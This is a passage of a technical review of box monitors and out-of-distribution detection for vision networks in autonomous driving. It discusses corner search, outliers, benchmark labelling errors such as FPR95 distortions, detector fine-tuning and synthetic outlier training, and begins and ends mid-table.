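- 011 if it is in the upper half
- 111 if it is close to the upper bound

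Neighbouring intervals differ in exactly one bit, so the Hamming distance between two strings is the number of steps between them. This is not true of Cheng's earlier two-bit code.

The five training vectors from the comparison of shapes show how the search works. Their tight box is [1, 5] × [1, 5]. With δ = 0.5, the border zones run from 1 to 1.5 and from 4.5 to 5.

| Training vector | String |
|---|---|
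| (1, 2) | 000 001 |
| (2, 1) | 001 000 |
| (3, 3) | 011 011 |
| (4, 5) | 011 111 |
| (5, 4) | 111 011 |

The four corners have the strings 000 000, 000 111, 111 000 and 111 111. None of them appears in the table, so all four are unsupported. But 000 000 is only one bit away from the string for (1, 2), and 111 111 is only one bit away from the string for (4, 5). The other two corners are at least two bits away from every training vector, so they remain if the engineer discards corners within one bit of the data. They are the corners near (1, 5) and (5, 1), where one neuron is high and the other is low, a combination that never occurred in training.

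For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues use a binary decision diagram and proceed in four steps:

1. Store the strings of all the training vectors.
2. Build the set of all corner strings and remove the training strings from it.
3. Expand the set of training strings by adding every string that differs from a member in one bit, and repeat this up to the chosen distance.
4. Remove the expanded set from the unsupported corners.

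If the monitor has several boxes, a corner of one box may lie well inside another. The method discards such corners, since the other box would accept an input there anyway.

Cheng and colleagues applied the search to two networks, one for MNIST digits with 40 monitored neurons and one for traffic signs with 84. For each network, they selected 1,000 unsupported corners, drew ten random vectors from each corner, and passed the vectors through the remaining layers. They report that many of the MNIST vectors received a high softmax probability, although their corners were more than three bits away from all the training data. An input that produced one of these vectors would get past both the box monitor and a threshold on the network's confidence.

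They also retrained the layers after the monitored one to give every digit a probability of 1/10 for vectors from these corners. They kept the earlier layers fixed, so the boxes remained valid. Afterwards, the sampled vectors got probabilities around 1/10, and accuracy on the test images hardly changed (98.80% before and 98.84% after). But the experiment covered only 1,000 of about a trillion corners.

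Cheng and colleagues' experiment shows that the network can be confidently wrong in the empty corners, but it gives no estimate of how often a car would encounter such a case. They drew the vectors directly at the monitored layer, without finding images that produce them. They also tried to identify which parts of an image make each neuron high or low, hoping to combine those parts into new images. This did not work because, on a 20 km/h sign, the areas responsible for a neuron's highest and lowest values overlapped considerably.

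### Outliers in the construction data

A single bad training input can also make a box too large. If a neuron's output stays between 0 and 5 on 9,999 images but reaches 50 on another, its range becomes ten times as wide.

Suppose someone mislabels a class B input in the *Outside the Box* example as class A, and the engineer does not remove misclassified inputs. If the input's feature vector is (0, 0.27), the box for class A grows from

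[0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]

to

[0, 0.52] × [0.27, 0.51]

which is more than nine times the area. The monitor previously rejected the input (0.25, 0.35), whose feature vector is about (0.23, 0.29). The network assigns this input to class A, and the enlarged box contains its vector, so the monitor now accepts it.

Removing misclassified inputs would solve the problem here, because the network still predicts B for the mislabelled input. It does not help if the network has learned the wrong label, since the prediction then matches the label. In that case, the guarantee that the monitor never rejects an input used to build it is a drawback, because the monitor will always accept the faulty input and everything else in the widened box.

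Clustering limits the damage if the outlier gets a cluster to itself, because only a tiny box then surrounds it. An engineer could also ignore each neuron's most extreme values. With 10,000 training vectors, dropping the ten lowest and ten highest values would make the bounds resistant to a few bad inputs. But with 84 independent neurons, this would raise the false-alarm rate from about 1.7% to 17%.

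Yang and colleagues had the same problem with their DINOv2 filter, which uses a distance threshold instead of boxes. The threshold also depends on the most unusual training images it must accept. On a dataset of rock photographs, which included a picture of a marble countertop, the threshold was often about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for the colon images. The filter combined with KNN accepted 52.5% of images from other domains. When they set the threshold to cover 98% of the training images instead of 99%, this fell to 27.9%. An engineer building a box monitor could look for unusual training images by checking which input sets each bound.

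### Objects the detector never reports

A box monitor inside an object detector can only check the objects that the detector reports. If the detector treats a sofa on the road as background, the monitor has no feature vector to check and raises no alarm.

Detectors often find nothing in out-of-distribution (OoD) images, which leaves a monitor with no detections to check. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the usual OoD benchmark for detectors. In one of the OoD sets, a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K detected nothing in 59% of the images, so a monitor could not have raised an alarm on any of them.

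Montoya and colleagues then built a new benchmark that compares the detections with the labelled unknown objects. They sorted the images by how closely the unknown objects resemble the known classes. For a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, a "near" object might be a zebra (close to "horse"), a fox (close to "dog") or a bed (close to "couch"). The "far" images contain none of these near classes. "Farther" images are everyday photographs shown to a detector trained on the street scenes of BDD100K.

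An unknown object counts as found if the area shared by a predicted rectangle and the object's labelled rectangle is at least half of the total area they cover together. The monitor should then reject the detection, but it may instead accept the object as a known class. The table shows what happened to the unknown objects with Faster R-CNN and two monitors, Energy and KNN. KNN is more similar to *BAM* than Energy is.

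| Unknown objects | Energy: rejected | Energy: accepted | Energy: not found | KNN: rejected | KNN: accepted | KNN: not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, MS-COCO | 25% | 16% | 59% | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| Near, OpenImages | 15% | 18% | 67% | 2% | 34% | 65% |
| Far, MS-COCO | 10% | 10% | 80% | 2% | 19% | 79% |
| Far, OpenImages | 7% | 6% | 88% | 1% | 12% | 87% |
| Farther, MS-COCO | 3% | 2% | 95% | 3% | 2% | 95% |
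| Farther, OpenImages | 3% | 1% | 96% | 3% | 1% | 96% |

The "not found" shares are 100% minus the other two shares. They differ slightly between the monitors even though the detector is the same, perhaps because of how the evaluation matches detections to objects.

The detector finds near objects more often than far ones, but the monitors also accept more of them as known. A zebra looks enough like a horse for the detector to draw a rectangle around it and for its feature vector to seem normal. Far objects are rarely mistaken for known ones, mainly because the detector doesn't report them. Montoya and colleagues note that this differs from image classification, where near classes are simply harder.

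A monitor can have a good FPR95 and still miss most unknown objects. LaRD, a tested method that reads an intermediate layer of the detector, had an FPR95 of 8.6% on the farther OpenImages set but caught only 3.4% of the labelled unknown objects. FPR95 is computed only over the detector's detections, and the detector produced no detection for most of the unknown objects.

These numbers overstate the danger on the road in one respect. Detectors learn to ignore everything outside their known classes, which is the right behavior for most objects. A car doesn't need to react to a fork on a table, and many of the farther photographs show scenes a car would never encounter. An ignored obstacle in the lane would be dangerous, but the benchmark doesn't separate obstacles from harmless objects.

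The results also depend on the detector and its confidence threshold. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, found about a quarter of the farther MS-COCO objects, compared with 5% for Faster R-CNN. Montoya and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give the best accuracy on known objects. They point out that a lower threshold would produce more detections and so give the monitor more chances to find unknown objects. But the monitor would also receive more detections of background.

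### Known objects in new conditions

Box monitors also wrongly reject familiar objects when the weather, light or camera changes. The earlier bound on false alarms does not cover these changes.

A small change in brightness can make the monitor reject inputs that the network still classifies correctly. If every input to the *Outside the Box* network becomes 10% brighter, both input values increase by 10%. The network has no constant terms, so its neuron values and class scores also increase by 10%, and all nine predictions for the training inputs stay correct. But the monitor now rejects five of the nine inputs. For example, the feature vector (0.40, 0.48) becomes (0.44, 0.528), and the second value exceeds the upper bound of 0.51 for class A.

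Such alarms are often partly justified with real detectors. In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) trained detectors to find vehicles and pedestrians in one driving dataset and tested them on others. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and more of its detections are correct.

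| Detector | Trained on | KITTI | BDD100K | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | KITTI | 66.0 | 44.8 | 44.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 42.7 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
| RetinaNet | KITTI | 60.6 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 43.9 | 65.5 | 49.2 |

All three datasets have the same classes, yet every detector did worse outside the dataset it was trained on. So if a monitor built on KITTI raises more alarms on BDD100K, some of those alarms reflect a real loss of performance, while others are for correct detections. An engineer needs labelled images from the new conditions to count each kind.

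Rahman and colleagues also warn against judging a detector on single frames, because an irrelevant change in viewpoint can sharply change its mAP between two consecutive frames and cause unnecessary alarms. They trained a second network to estimate the detector's mAP over ten frames at a time, sorting each group of frames into one of five performance levels. When the detector was Faster R-CNN, the second network chose the wrong level for 18 to 35% of the groups. Unlike a box monitor, their approach needs labelled video from a second dataset.

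An engineer could also count a box monitor's alarms over ten frames, so that a brief burst would have less effect than alarms from a persistent change such as fog. Waiting ten frames is reasonable for deciding whether the weather has changed, but too long for reacting to an unknown object in the lane.

### Inputs crafted to stay inside the boxes

The failures described so far are accidental, but someone could also try to alter an input so that the network makes a mistake while the feature vector stays inside a box. Nothing in the construction of a box monitor prevents this, because the monitor only checks whether the neuron values at the monitored layer fall within a box, which does not ensure that the prediction is correct.

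Cheng and colleagues showed that such inputs exist for their digit network. They used an optimization method to alter training images until their feature vectors fell into a chosen corner of a box. In one case, the network classified an altered "1" as a "4". The method often failed when the corners were small, but Cheng and colleagues say these failures do not prove that such images are impossible; only formal verification could.

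A box monitor on its own is not a security measure against manipulated inputs. The robust construction described earlier does not help, because it only prevents alarms near training inputs. A proof that covers every vector in a box still holds for manipulated inputs whose vectors fall inside the box, but an attacker could aim for a wrong output that the proof does not exclude.

### What learning theory rules out

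Better boxes or better features might reduce all these errors, but learning theory limits what any monitor can achieve. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) treats the problem as distinguishing two distributions, one that the learner samples during training and another that appears only in use.

If the two distributions overlap, no monitor can be perfect. Suppose the values for known inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those for unknown inputs from 0.8 to 1.8. A value of 0.9 could come from either. If both kinds of input are equally common, every monitor is wrong on at least 10% of inputs.

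Images of most new classes hardly overlap with images of known ones, since few people would mistake a sofa for a car. But feature collapse can make the classes overlap at the monitored layer, and the limit then applies to any monitor that uses this layer.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* proves that detection can be unlearnable even when known and unknown inputs don't overlap. Boxes illustrate one reason. Suppose the training values lie in [0, 1] and [2, 3]. A value of 1.5 might belong to a new class, or to a known class that is rare in the training data. The training data fit both a monitor with one box, [0, 3], and a monitor with two smaller boxes. The engineer has to choose between them, for example by setting the number of clusters, and that choice is an assumption about the unknown inputs.

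In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) use the standard framework of "probably approximately correct" learning. Roughly, a problem is learnable if some method, given enough data, gets close to the best possible result with high probability for every distribution in a given family. They find a condition that OoD detection must meet to be learnable and prove that it is not learnable in several scenarios.

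They add that some of the conditions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice, and they give theoretical support for several existing detectors. The 2025 paper weakens the requirement from uniform learnability, where a single amount of data must be enough in every case, to non-uniform learnability, where the amount can depend on the case. Several negative results then become positive, and the paper provides algorithms for the cases in which detection is learnable. With the weaker guarantee, however, an engineer may not know how much data is enough for a particular road.

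These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every kind of unknown input without any assumptions. This fits the earlier finding that bounding the miss rate requires a sample of the unknown objects. The theorems don't predict how many unknown objects a given box monitor will miss.

### Do these monitors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that an OoD detector should test whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, which neither feature-based nor confidence-based monitors do. A feature-based monitor, such as a box monitor, checks whether the input's features are far from those seen in training. A confidence-based monitor checks whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. They argue that no small adjustment can turn either check into a test for a different distribution.

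The objection also applies to many proposed improvements. Li and colleagues examined combinations of features and logits, larger models and datasets, ensembles, an extra "unseen" class, and training with examples of outliers, and conclude that none of these removes the mismatch. Generative models, which learn what the training images look like instead of how to classify them, also have limitations.

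One reply is that a safety monitor doesn't have to decide whether an input is OoD. Guérin and colleagues hold that it should reject wrong predictions and accept right ones. This removes part of the objection. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a confidence-based monitor rejects an ambiguous image of a known class, but the network's prediction for such an image may well be wrong, and rejecting it is then useful. The monitor still fails by both standards on the dogs that the network confuses with cats, because it accepts them and any prediction for them is wrong.

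Li and colleagues' main argument concerns networks that learned only to separate the known classes. It applies less to the DINOv2 filter when the unseen images are unrelated to the known ones, because DINOv2 was trained on much broader data and may have learned other differences. Yang and colleagues found that its features separated colon tissue from chest X-rays almost perfectly, though they think DINOv2 had probably seen neither kind of image before. Used alone, however, DINOv2's features were worse than those of the fine-tuned networks at detecting unseen classes within the same domain. Averaged over ten datasets, KNN accepted 80% of images from these classes with DINOv2's features and about 62 to 64% with the fine-tuned networks' features.

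Li and colleagues also accept that existing detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. A monitor that tests for something slightly different from whether an object is unknown can still catch many unknown objects, as long as the two usually coincide. Whether they do depends on which classes the network had to separate in training. For example, training on foxes as well as airplanes, cats and trucks would make a network more likely to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. An engineer can therefore test a box monitor on new classes that closely resemble the known ones, where its results are most likely to be wrong.

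## How benchmarks misstate detection rates

Most of the object-detection results above are FPR95 values, and many come from the same few sets of test images. Engineers can't use these values to work out how often a car will overlook or misjudge an unknown object, because the metric leaves out much of what happens on the road and some of the test images are mislabelled.

### What FPR95 leaves out

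FPR95 is measured with a threshold that accepts 95% of known objects, so the monitor rejects one known object in twenty. If a frame shows ten known objects and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

At ten frames per second, about four frames every second would contain a false alarm. To reduce this to 1% of frames, the monitor would have to accept 99.9% of known objects. It would then also accept more unknown objects, and FPR95 does not show how many more. Two monitors with the same FPR95 may accept very different shares of unknown objects at the 99.9% setting.

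FPR95 also doesn't depend on how common unknown objects are. Suppose a monitor has an FPR95 of 10%. In a test with 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown objects, it rejects 50 known objects and 900 unknown ones, so about 95% of its alarms are correct. On a road where one detection in 1,000 is an unknown object, 100,000 detections include 100 unknown objects and 99,900 known ones. The monitor rejects 90 unknown objects and 4,995 known ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

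Benchmarks don't count objects that the detector never reports. For the usual OoD sets, Montoya and colleagues measured the share of images in which Faster R-CNN detects nothing. The table lists the known data first and the OoD images second.

| Detector | PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages | BDD100K, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27% | 36% | 59% | 45% |
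| Retrained with VOS | 24% | 33% | 54% | 40% |

None of these images affects the FPR95. The two detectors also respond to different numbers of images, so their FPR95 values are calculated from different sets of detections.

Even a correct rejection may have nothing to do with the unknown object. Montoya and colleagues describe a picture of camels in which the detector misses the animals and wrongly reports a car. A monitor that rejects the "car" improves its FPR95, although neither the detector nor the monitor has detected the camels.

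### Known objects in the OoD test sets

The usual benchmark, from the VOS paper, takes its known data from PASCAL-VOC and BDD100K and its OoD images from MS-COCO and OpenImages. It labels whole images as OoD, not individual objects, and counts every detection in them as a hallucination, which is valid only if no OoD image contains an object of a known class. If an "OoD" photograph has a parked car in the background, the detector may correctly find the car and the monitor may correctly accept it, but the benchmark counts that acceptance as a miss.

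He et al. audited the OpenImages set in 2025 and later extended the work. They ran a detector trained on a newer edition of OpenImages, which recognizes more than 500 categories, on all 1,852 images. It found 220 objects of the known classes in 104 images, or 5.6% of the set. These objects made up 12.75% of the PASCAL-VOC detector's detections and 13.77% of the BDD100K detector's. The share of detections is higher than the share of images, probably because detectors find known objects more reliably than unknown ones and one street scene can contain several cars.

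The often-quoted 13% is therefore a share of reported objects in one OoD set, not a share of images. It is also an estimate, because the detector used for the audit can miss or misclassify objects.

Montoya and colleagues checked the benchmark separately and found the same problem in both the MS-COCO and OpenImages images. They first removed images with labelled objects of known classes, then inspected the rest by hand. Many of the remaining errors involved unlabelled people or parts of people. Others involved dining tables, a known class in PASCAL-VOC. The labels in those pictures covered the spoons, knives, glasses and food, but not the table.

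Image classification has the same problem. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined the out-of-distribution test sets commonly used for ImageNet-1k classifiers and found that in some of them, more than half of the data contained objects of known classes. They built a replacement, NINCO, and checked every image in it.

### How mislabelled objects change the result

Let f be the true FPR95, p the share of detections in the OoD set that show known objects, and a the share of those known objects that the monitor accepts. The test then measures

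measured FPR95 = (1 − p) × f + p × a

In a test set of 1,000 detections labelled as unknown objects, p = 13% means that 130 are actually known objects. A monitor with a true FPR95 of 10% wrongly accepts 87 of the 870 unknown objects. If it also correctly accepts 95% of the known ones, or about 124, all 211 count as misses. The measured FPR95 is then 21%, about twice the true value.

The distortion is greatest for good monitors:

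| True FPR95 | Measured FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 30% | 38% |
| 60% | 65% |

If two monitors accept the same share of the mislabelled objects, their ranking stays the same and the gap between them shrinks by 13%. The shares may differ, though, because a car in an OpenImages photograph can look quite different from the cars in BDD100K. If a monitor rejects the car because of the photograph's style, the benchmark counts this false alarm as a correct detection. This could favour SAFE, which responds strongly to an image's source.

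To measure the effect directly, He and colleagues removed the 104 affected images and recomputed the FPR95. It fell by 9.85 percentage points for PASCAL-VOC and by 5.58 for BDD100K. They don't say which monitor produced these figures.

The fall for PASCAL-VOC is larger than the formula can explain for any of the seven monitors tested on these data. Even if the monitor accepted every mislabelled object, a distortion of 9.85 points would require a true FPR95 of 23% or less, and the lowest FPR95 measured among the seven was 53%. The excess may arise because removing a whole image also removes any unknown objects in it. Subtracting ten points from other published results would therefore be unjustified.

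### Unusual objects in the known data

The ID test sets have the opposite fault, because some of their images contain unknown objects. He et al. searched for these objects with a pretrained detector, since there were too many predictions to check by hand (about 200,000 for BDD100K and 20,000 for PASCAL-VOC). They found at least one unknown object, such as a camel, in 8.7% of the PASCAL-VOC images and 16.5% of the BDD100K images.

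If the in-distribution (ID) test set contains a camel that the detector calls a horse, and the monitor rejects it, the test records a false alarm. Suppose 40 of 1,000 detections in the ID set are really unknown objects and the monitor rejects 30 of them. A 95% acceptance rate allows 50 rejections in total, which leaves 20 for the 960 known objects. The monitor therefore accepts about 98% of the known objects instead of the intended 95%. The threshold is too loose, so the monitor misses more unknown objects than it would at the intended setting.

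Some real known objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, also loosen the threshold because they look odd. He and his colleagues removed these outliers from PASCAL-VOC and repeated the test with the OpenImages set. The table gives the FPR95 of five of the seven monitors on a YOLO detector.

| Monitor | All known objects | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 71.6% | 68.0% |
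| Energy | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| BAM | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| KNN | 53.8% | 44.7% |

This is the only before-and-after comparison that the audit gives for BAM, and it removes outliers without correcting any mislabelled objects. An outlier may be a correctly labelled but strange-looking bird, and a monitor in use will have to deal with such birds. The figures without outliers therefore describe an easier task, and He and colleagues recommend reporting figures both with and without them. They identified the outliers with a distance-based technique from the paper that introduced KNN. Removing objects far from the rest of their class helps KNN and similar monitors, including BAM.

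### Which BAM results are affected

Twelve of the 18 comparisons with VOS in *BAM* use the MS-COCO and OpenImages sets from the VOS benchmark. For the other six, *BAM* uses its own set of PASCAL-VOC images, with known objects removed by hand.

He and colleagues measured the share of mislabelled objects only for OpenImages, the dataset used for six of BAM's published FPR95 values. With BDD100K as the known data, these values are 31.25%, 8.52% and 26.74% for the three backbones, and with KITTI they are 1.63%, 2.54% and 5.07%. The 53% for BAM on a YOLO detector also comes from OpenImages.

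If 13.77% of the detections are mislabelled and the monitor accepts 95% of those, the formula corrects the 31.25% figure to a true FPR95 of about 21%. The same assumptions can't hold for the 8.52% figure, because the mislabelled objects alone would produce at least 13%. Either that detector reported fewer known objects, or the monitor rejected many of them because they looked different from the BDD100K training data. The KITTI values are lower still. The correction therefore has to be worked out for each detector from what it reported.

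BAM's advantage over VOS doesn't depend on the affected images. On the hand-filtered set, BAM had the lower FPR95 in five of the six comparisons.

### A different OoD set can change the ranking

Clean labels are not enough to determine which monitor is best. He et al. built two new OoD sets, one near and one far, each with about 1,000 OpenImages photographs. They checked the photographs first with a detector and then by hand. The far set includes some pictures with no recognizable object. The table gives the FPR95 on detectors retrained to suppress hallucinations, with PASCAL-VOC as the in-distribution data.

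| Monitor | Faster R-CNN, near | Faster R-CNN, far | RT-DETR, near | RT-DETR, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 50% | 56% | 49% | 53% |
| Energy | 61% | 56% | 98% | 97% |
| BAM | 63% | 47% | 39% | 50% |
| KNN | 59% | 42% | 40% | 49% |

On Faster R-CNN, Mahalanobis distance beats BAM by 13 percentage points on near objects and loses to it by 9 on far ones. Among the seven monitors, BAM ranks fifth on the near set and second on the far set. A paper that reported only one set could make either monitor look clearly better, depending on the set.

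On RT-DETR, BAM leads KNN on near objects and trails it on far ones, but each difference amounts to only about ten detections, so it means little. The far set is also harder for BAM there, whereas on Faster R-CNN it is easier. (The BDD100K results for the two detectors are identical to the last digit, which is probably a copying error, so the table leaves them out.)

The choice of OoD set can also greatly change the absolute numbers. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* found 655 OoD images, belonging to 522 classes, in the ImageNet validation set. Every combination of classifier and detector tested on them had an FPR95 of at least 51%. For leading methods, the FPR95 on these images was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, although both sets use the same known classes and were checked for known objects.

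Some test sets are especially hard for one network. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) criticizes ImageNet-O for this reason. Its creators selected images that fooled ResNet-50's softmax confidence, so a different network can do better on them without being better at recognizing unknown objects in general.

### Tuning on the test data

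A monitor's measured FPR95 will tend to be lower than its true FPR95 if its developers chose the settings on the OoD images used for the final test. Suppose ten settings all have a true FPR95 of 30%, and the test contains 140 hallucinations. The measured values will vary by chance around 30%, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If the errors of the ten settings are independent, the lowest measured value will be about 24% on average. In practice the errors are correlated because every setting is tested on the same images, so the understatement is smaller.

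Retraining on the test classes can have a much larger effect. In one experiment, He and colleagues collected about 1,000 images of horses, which a BDD100K detector often reported as pedestrians. They used 100 of the images to teach the detector to treat horses as background and tested it on the other 900. The number of false pedestrian detections fell from over 1,000 to roughly 300.

He et al. reasonably present this as a way to repair a known fault. But the detector was retrained on horses, so the result doesn't show how it would handle an animal missing from the retraining data, such as a camel. In their main tests, the retraining and test categories don't overlap.

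The choice of threshold can cause the same problem. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, they gave five of them the threshold with the best F1 score. Finding that threshold requires labelled examples of what the monitor should reject. The box monitor from *Outside the Box* had no threshold to adjust, so it didn't benefit from this tuning. An engineer who wants a fair test should choose every setting using one collection of unknown objects and run the final test on another with different classes.

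### Counting the system's actual errors

Guérin and colleagues use two scores to measure how well a monitor rejects wrong predictions. Recall is the share of the network's wrong predictions that the monitor rejects, and precision is the share of rejected predictions that were wrong.

This invented example compares these scores with FPR95. Two monitors check a network's 1,000 predictions, 900 on known classes and 100 on new ones.

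| Input and prediction | Number | Rejected by monitor A | Rejected by monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, right prediction | 860 | 43 | 15 |
| Known class, wrong prediction | 40 | 2 | 30 |
| New class | 100 | 80 | 70 |

Both monitors reject 45 of the 900 ID inputs, so both accept exactly 95%. Monitor A accepts 20 of the 100 new-class inputs and monitor B accepts 30, so A has the better FPR95 (20% versus 30%).

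The network made 140 wrong predictions. Monitor A caught 82 of them (59%) and monitor B caught 100 (71%). Of A's 125 rejections, 66% were justified, compared with 87% of B's 115. B is better on both measures, but FPR95 doesn't reflect this because it counts all ID inputs the same way, whether or not the network classified them correctly.

The result depends on how many new-class inputs the test contains. With 1,000 of them instead of 100, monitor A would catch 77% of all errors and monitor B 70%. An engineer who uses recall therefore needs a realistic estimate of how often unknown objects occur.

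Guérin and colleagues used recall and precision to test whether a box monitor should include training images that the network misclassifies. They built a simple version of *Outside the Box* without clustering and ran it in all 54 test settings.

| Data used to build the boxes | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| All training images | 75% | 68% |
| Only correctly classified images | 77% | 68% |

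The gain is small but consistent across the settings, even though one of the networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images.

In object detection, recall leaves out the unknown objects that the detector never reports. Montoya and colleagues therefore add measures from research on open-set detection, which treats "unknown" as a class that the system should find. One is the share of all labelled unknown objects that the system recognizes as unknown. Another, which they call the normalized open-set error, is the share it mistakes for known objects.

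### Reasons to keep the standard metrics

Open-set measures also have a weakness, because they need a label for every unknown object in every image. If the monitor correctly rejects an unlabelled object, these measures count the rejection as an error. FPR95 handles that case correctly as long as the image contains no known objects. Montoya and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of measure.

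Scores based on the network's errors are hard to compare between papers. Two networks trained on the same data make different mistakes, so the same monitor can catch 70% of one network's errors and 80% of the other's. FPR95 also depends on the network, but the correct verdict for each test object is the same for every network, and its value doesn't change when a test contains more or fewer unknown objects.

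Shared tests also make results easier to reproduce. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes how OpenOOD, a benchmark library for image classification, fixes the near and far sets for each collection of known images and reports AUROC and FPR95 for all methods. According to He and colleagues, OpenOOD did not cover object detection as of March 2025. Object detection researchers have continued to rely on the VOS benchmark, and *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* still used its trained detectors in 2026.

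## Retraining the detector, updating the monitor and combining monitors

A box monitor leaves the detector unchanged and can only filter its detections. Engineers who need fewer errors can retrain the detector, update the monitor using its alarms, or add monitors that check something other than neuron values.

### Teaching the detector to treat similar objects as background

Many object detectors give each region of the image an objectness score and drop low-scoring regions as background. He et al. fine-tune the detector, which means training the finished network a little further, so that it gives unknown objects a low score and fewer hallucinations reach the monitor. The extra training images show "proximal" OoD samples, which are objects that resemble the known classes without belonging to them.

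The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a few similar categories for each known class. None may overlap with a known class, but one category can serve several classes, such as "cat" and "dog". He and colleagues took suggestions from a large language model.
2. Collect about 2,000 images of these categories from Caltech 256, a varied collection of object photographs, and discard any image in which a second detector finds a known class.
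3. Train the detector for 20 more passes through the data, using the original training images and the new ones. Any detection in a proximal image counts as an error.
4. Choose a version from these passes that suppresses many hallucinations and still detects known objects well.

The training objective adds the errors on both kinds of image:

L = L(known images) + λ × L(proximal images)

A larger λ makes the detector more cautious about unknown objects.

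Similar objects are useful because they force the detector to draw a tight boundary around each known class, which should also exclude less similar objects. In a test that supports this, He and colleagues ranked candidate categories by how close their names were in meaning to the known classes, then fine-tuned one detector on the closest categories and another on the most distant. Hallucinations on the near test images fell from 770 to 143 with the closest categories and to 226 with the most distant. On the far images, they fell from 574 to 60 and 108, respectively.

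The next table gives the number of hallucinations that BDD100K detectors produced on the near and far test sets, with KNN as the filter.

| Detector | OoD images | Original | Filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | near | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| YOLOv10 | far | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |
| Faster R-CNN | near | 2,576 | 1,302 | 394 | 207 |
| Faster R-CNN | far | 1,634 | 813 | 242 | 167 |
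| RT-DETR | near | 3,145 | 1,952 | 967 | 525 |
| RT-DETR | far | 1,220 | 708 | 426 | 240 |

Fine-tuning and filtering together removed about 91% of YOLOv10's hallucinations, while the 2025 conference paper had reported 88%. The combined reduction was also 91% for Faster R-CNN, but only 82% for RT-DETR. With PASCAL-VOC as the known data, it was 86% for YOLOv10, 72% for Faster R-CNN and 78% for RT-DETR.

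Fine-tuning did most of the work. On YOLOv10 it removed 84% of the hallucinations by itself, while the filter alone removed 46%.

The 91% reduction is slightly overstated because the YOLOv10 counts match filter thresholds that He and colleagues set after removing unusual known objects from the data. With those objects included, by the published FPR95 values, KNN would leave about 150 of the 1,367 hallucinations, an 89% reduction, and BAM would leave about 168 (88%). The choice between KNN and a box monitor therefore makes little difference to the total once the detector has been fine-tuned.

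He et al. also counted hallucinations on the test sets during training and apparently used the counts to choose the final version, so the true reduction may be somewhat smaller than reported.

### What fine-tuning costs

On BDD100K, the YOLOv10 detector's mAP fell from about 26.3 to 25.6, but its results on small and partly hidden objects hardly changed. Fine-tuning adds no inference time because the network keeps the same structure.

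Faster R-CNN needed another change. It computes a probability for "background" but normally ignores it when choosing the final label. He and colleagues added a rule that drops a detection if background is its most likely class. Before any fine-tuning, this rule lowered the mAP on BDD100K from 26.4 to 25.2. It also reduced the share of known objects that the detector found from 71.6% to 63.9%, while the share of detections that were correct rose from 61.3% to 76.2%. Although the drop in mAP is small, missing more known objects is a serious problem for a car, which must not overlook pedestrians.

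Some hallucinations survive both fine-tuning and filtering. He et al. show a white tiger cub detected as a cat, a monkey on grass detected as a bird, and a sculpture of a bear in clothes detected as a person. Maps of the image regions that influenced the detector suggest that hallucinations occurred partly because the original detector often reacted to the background, such as the trees behind a supposed bird. After fine-tuning, it relied more on the object itself.

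A more serious problem is that the detector learns to ignore unknown objects. Suppose that before fine-tuning it reported a horse on the road as a pedestrian. The label was wrong, but the car would have braked. If the fine-tuned detector classifies the horse as background, the hallucination count falls, but the box monitor has no detection to check and the car may hit the horse.

He and colleagues want to prevent unnecessary emergency braking, and ignoring a statue beside the road serves that purpose. But their counts don't distinguish the statue from an obstacle in the lane, so an engineer who uses this method needs another way to find obstacles, such as a radar or laser sensor.

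### Giving unknown objects a class of their own

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, instead train the detector to report unknown objects. Their method, SynOE-OD, adds one class for all unknown objects to the known classes. The training examples are synthetic:

1. ChatGPT provides a list of 90 things that would be unusual in a street, such as a penguin or a printer.
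2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, paints one of them into a real street photograph, either on an empty patch of road or in place of a known object.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects named in a text, checks the result and draws a tight rectangle around the new object.
4. The detector trains on these images with the additional class.

The third step matters because the generator doesn't always paint what the text describes. If it replaces a car with another car instead of a penguin, the method restores the original car and its label. If Grounding DINO finds nothing, the method deletes the label. In one comparison, this check found 1,307 repainted cars. Restoring them raised the average precision (AP) for cars, one of the per-class scores that mAP averages, from 51.0 to 54.7.

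The main training set has 10,702 images from the driving dataset NuImages, with 82,197 labels for known objects and 15,604 for synthetic ones. Ilyas and colleagues compared the resulting detector with VOS and with a known-classes detector, which was trained only on known objects. In the table, any detection by the known-classes detector counts as a report of an unknown object, whatever its label. False reports are in brackets.

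| Test set | Unknown objects | Found, known classes only | Found, VOS | Found, SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 (144) | 16 (17) | 474 (471) |
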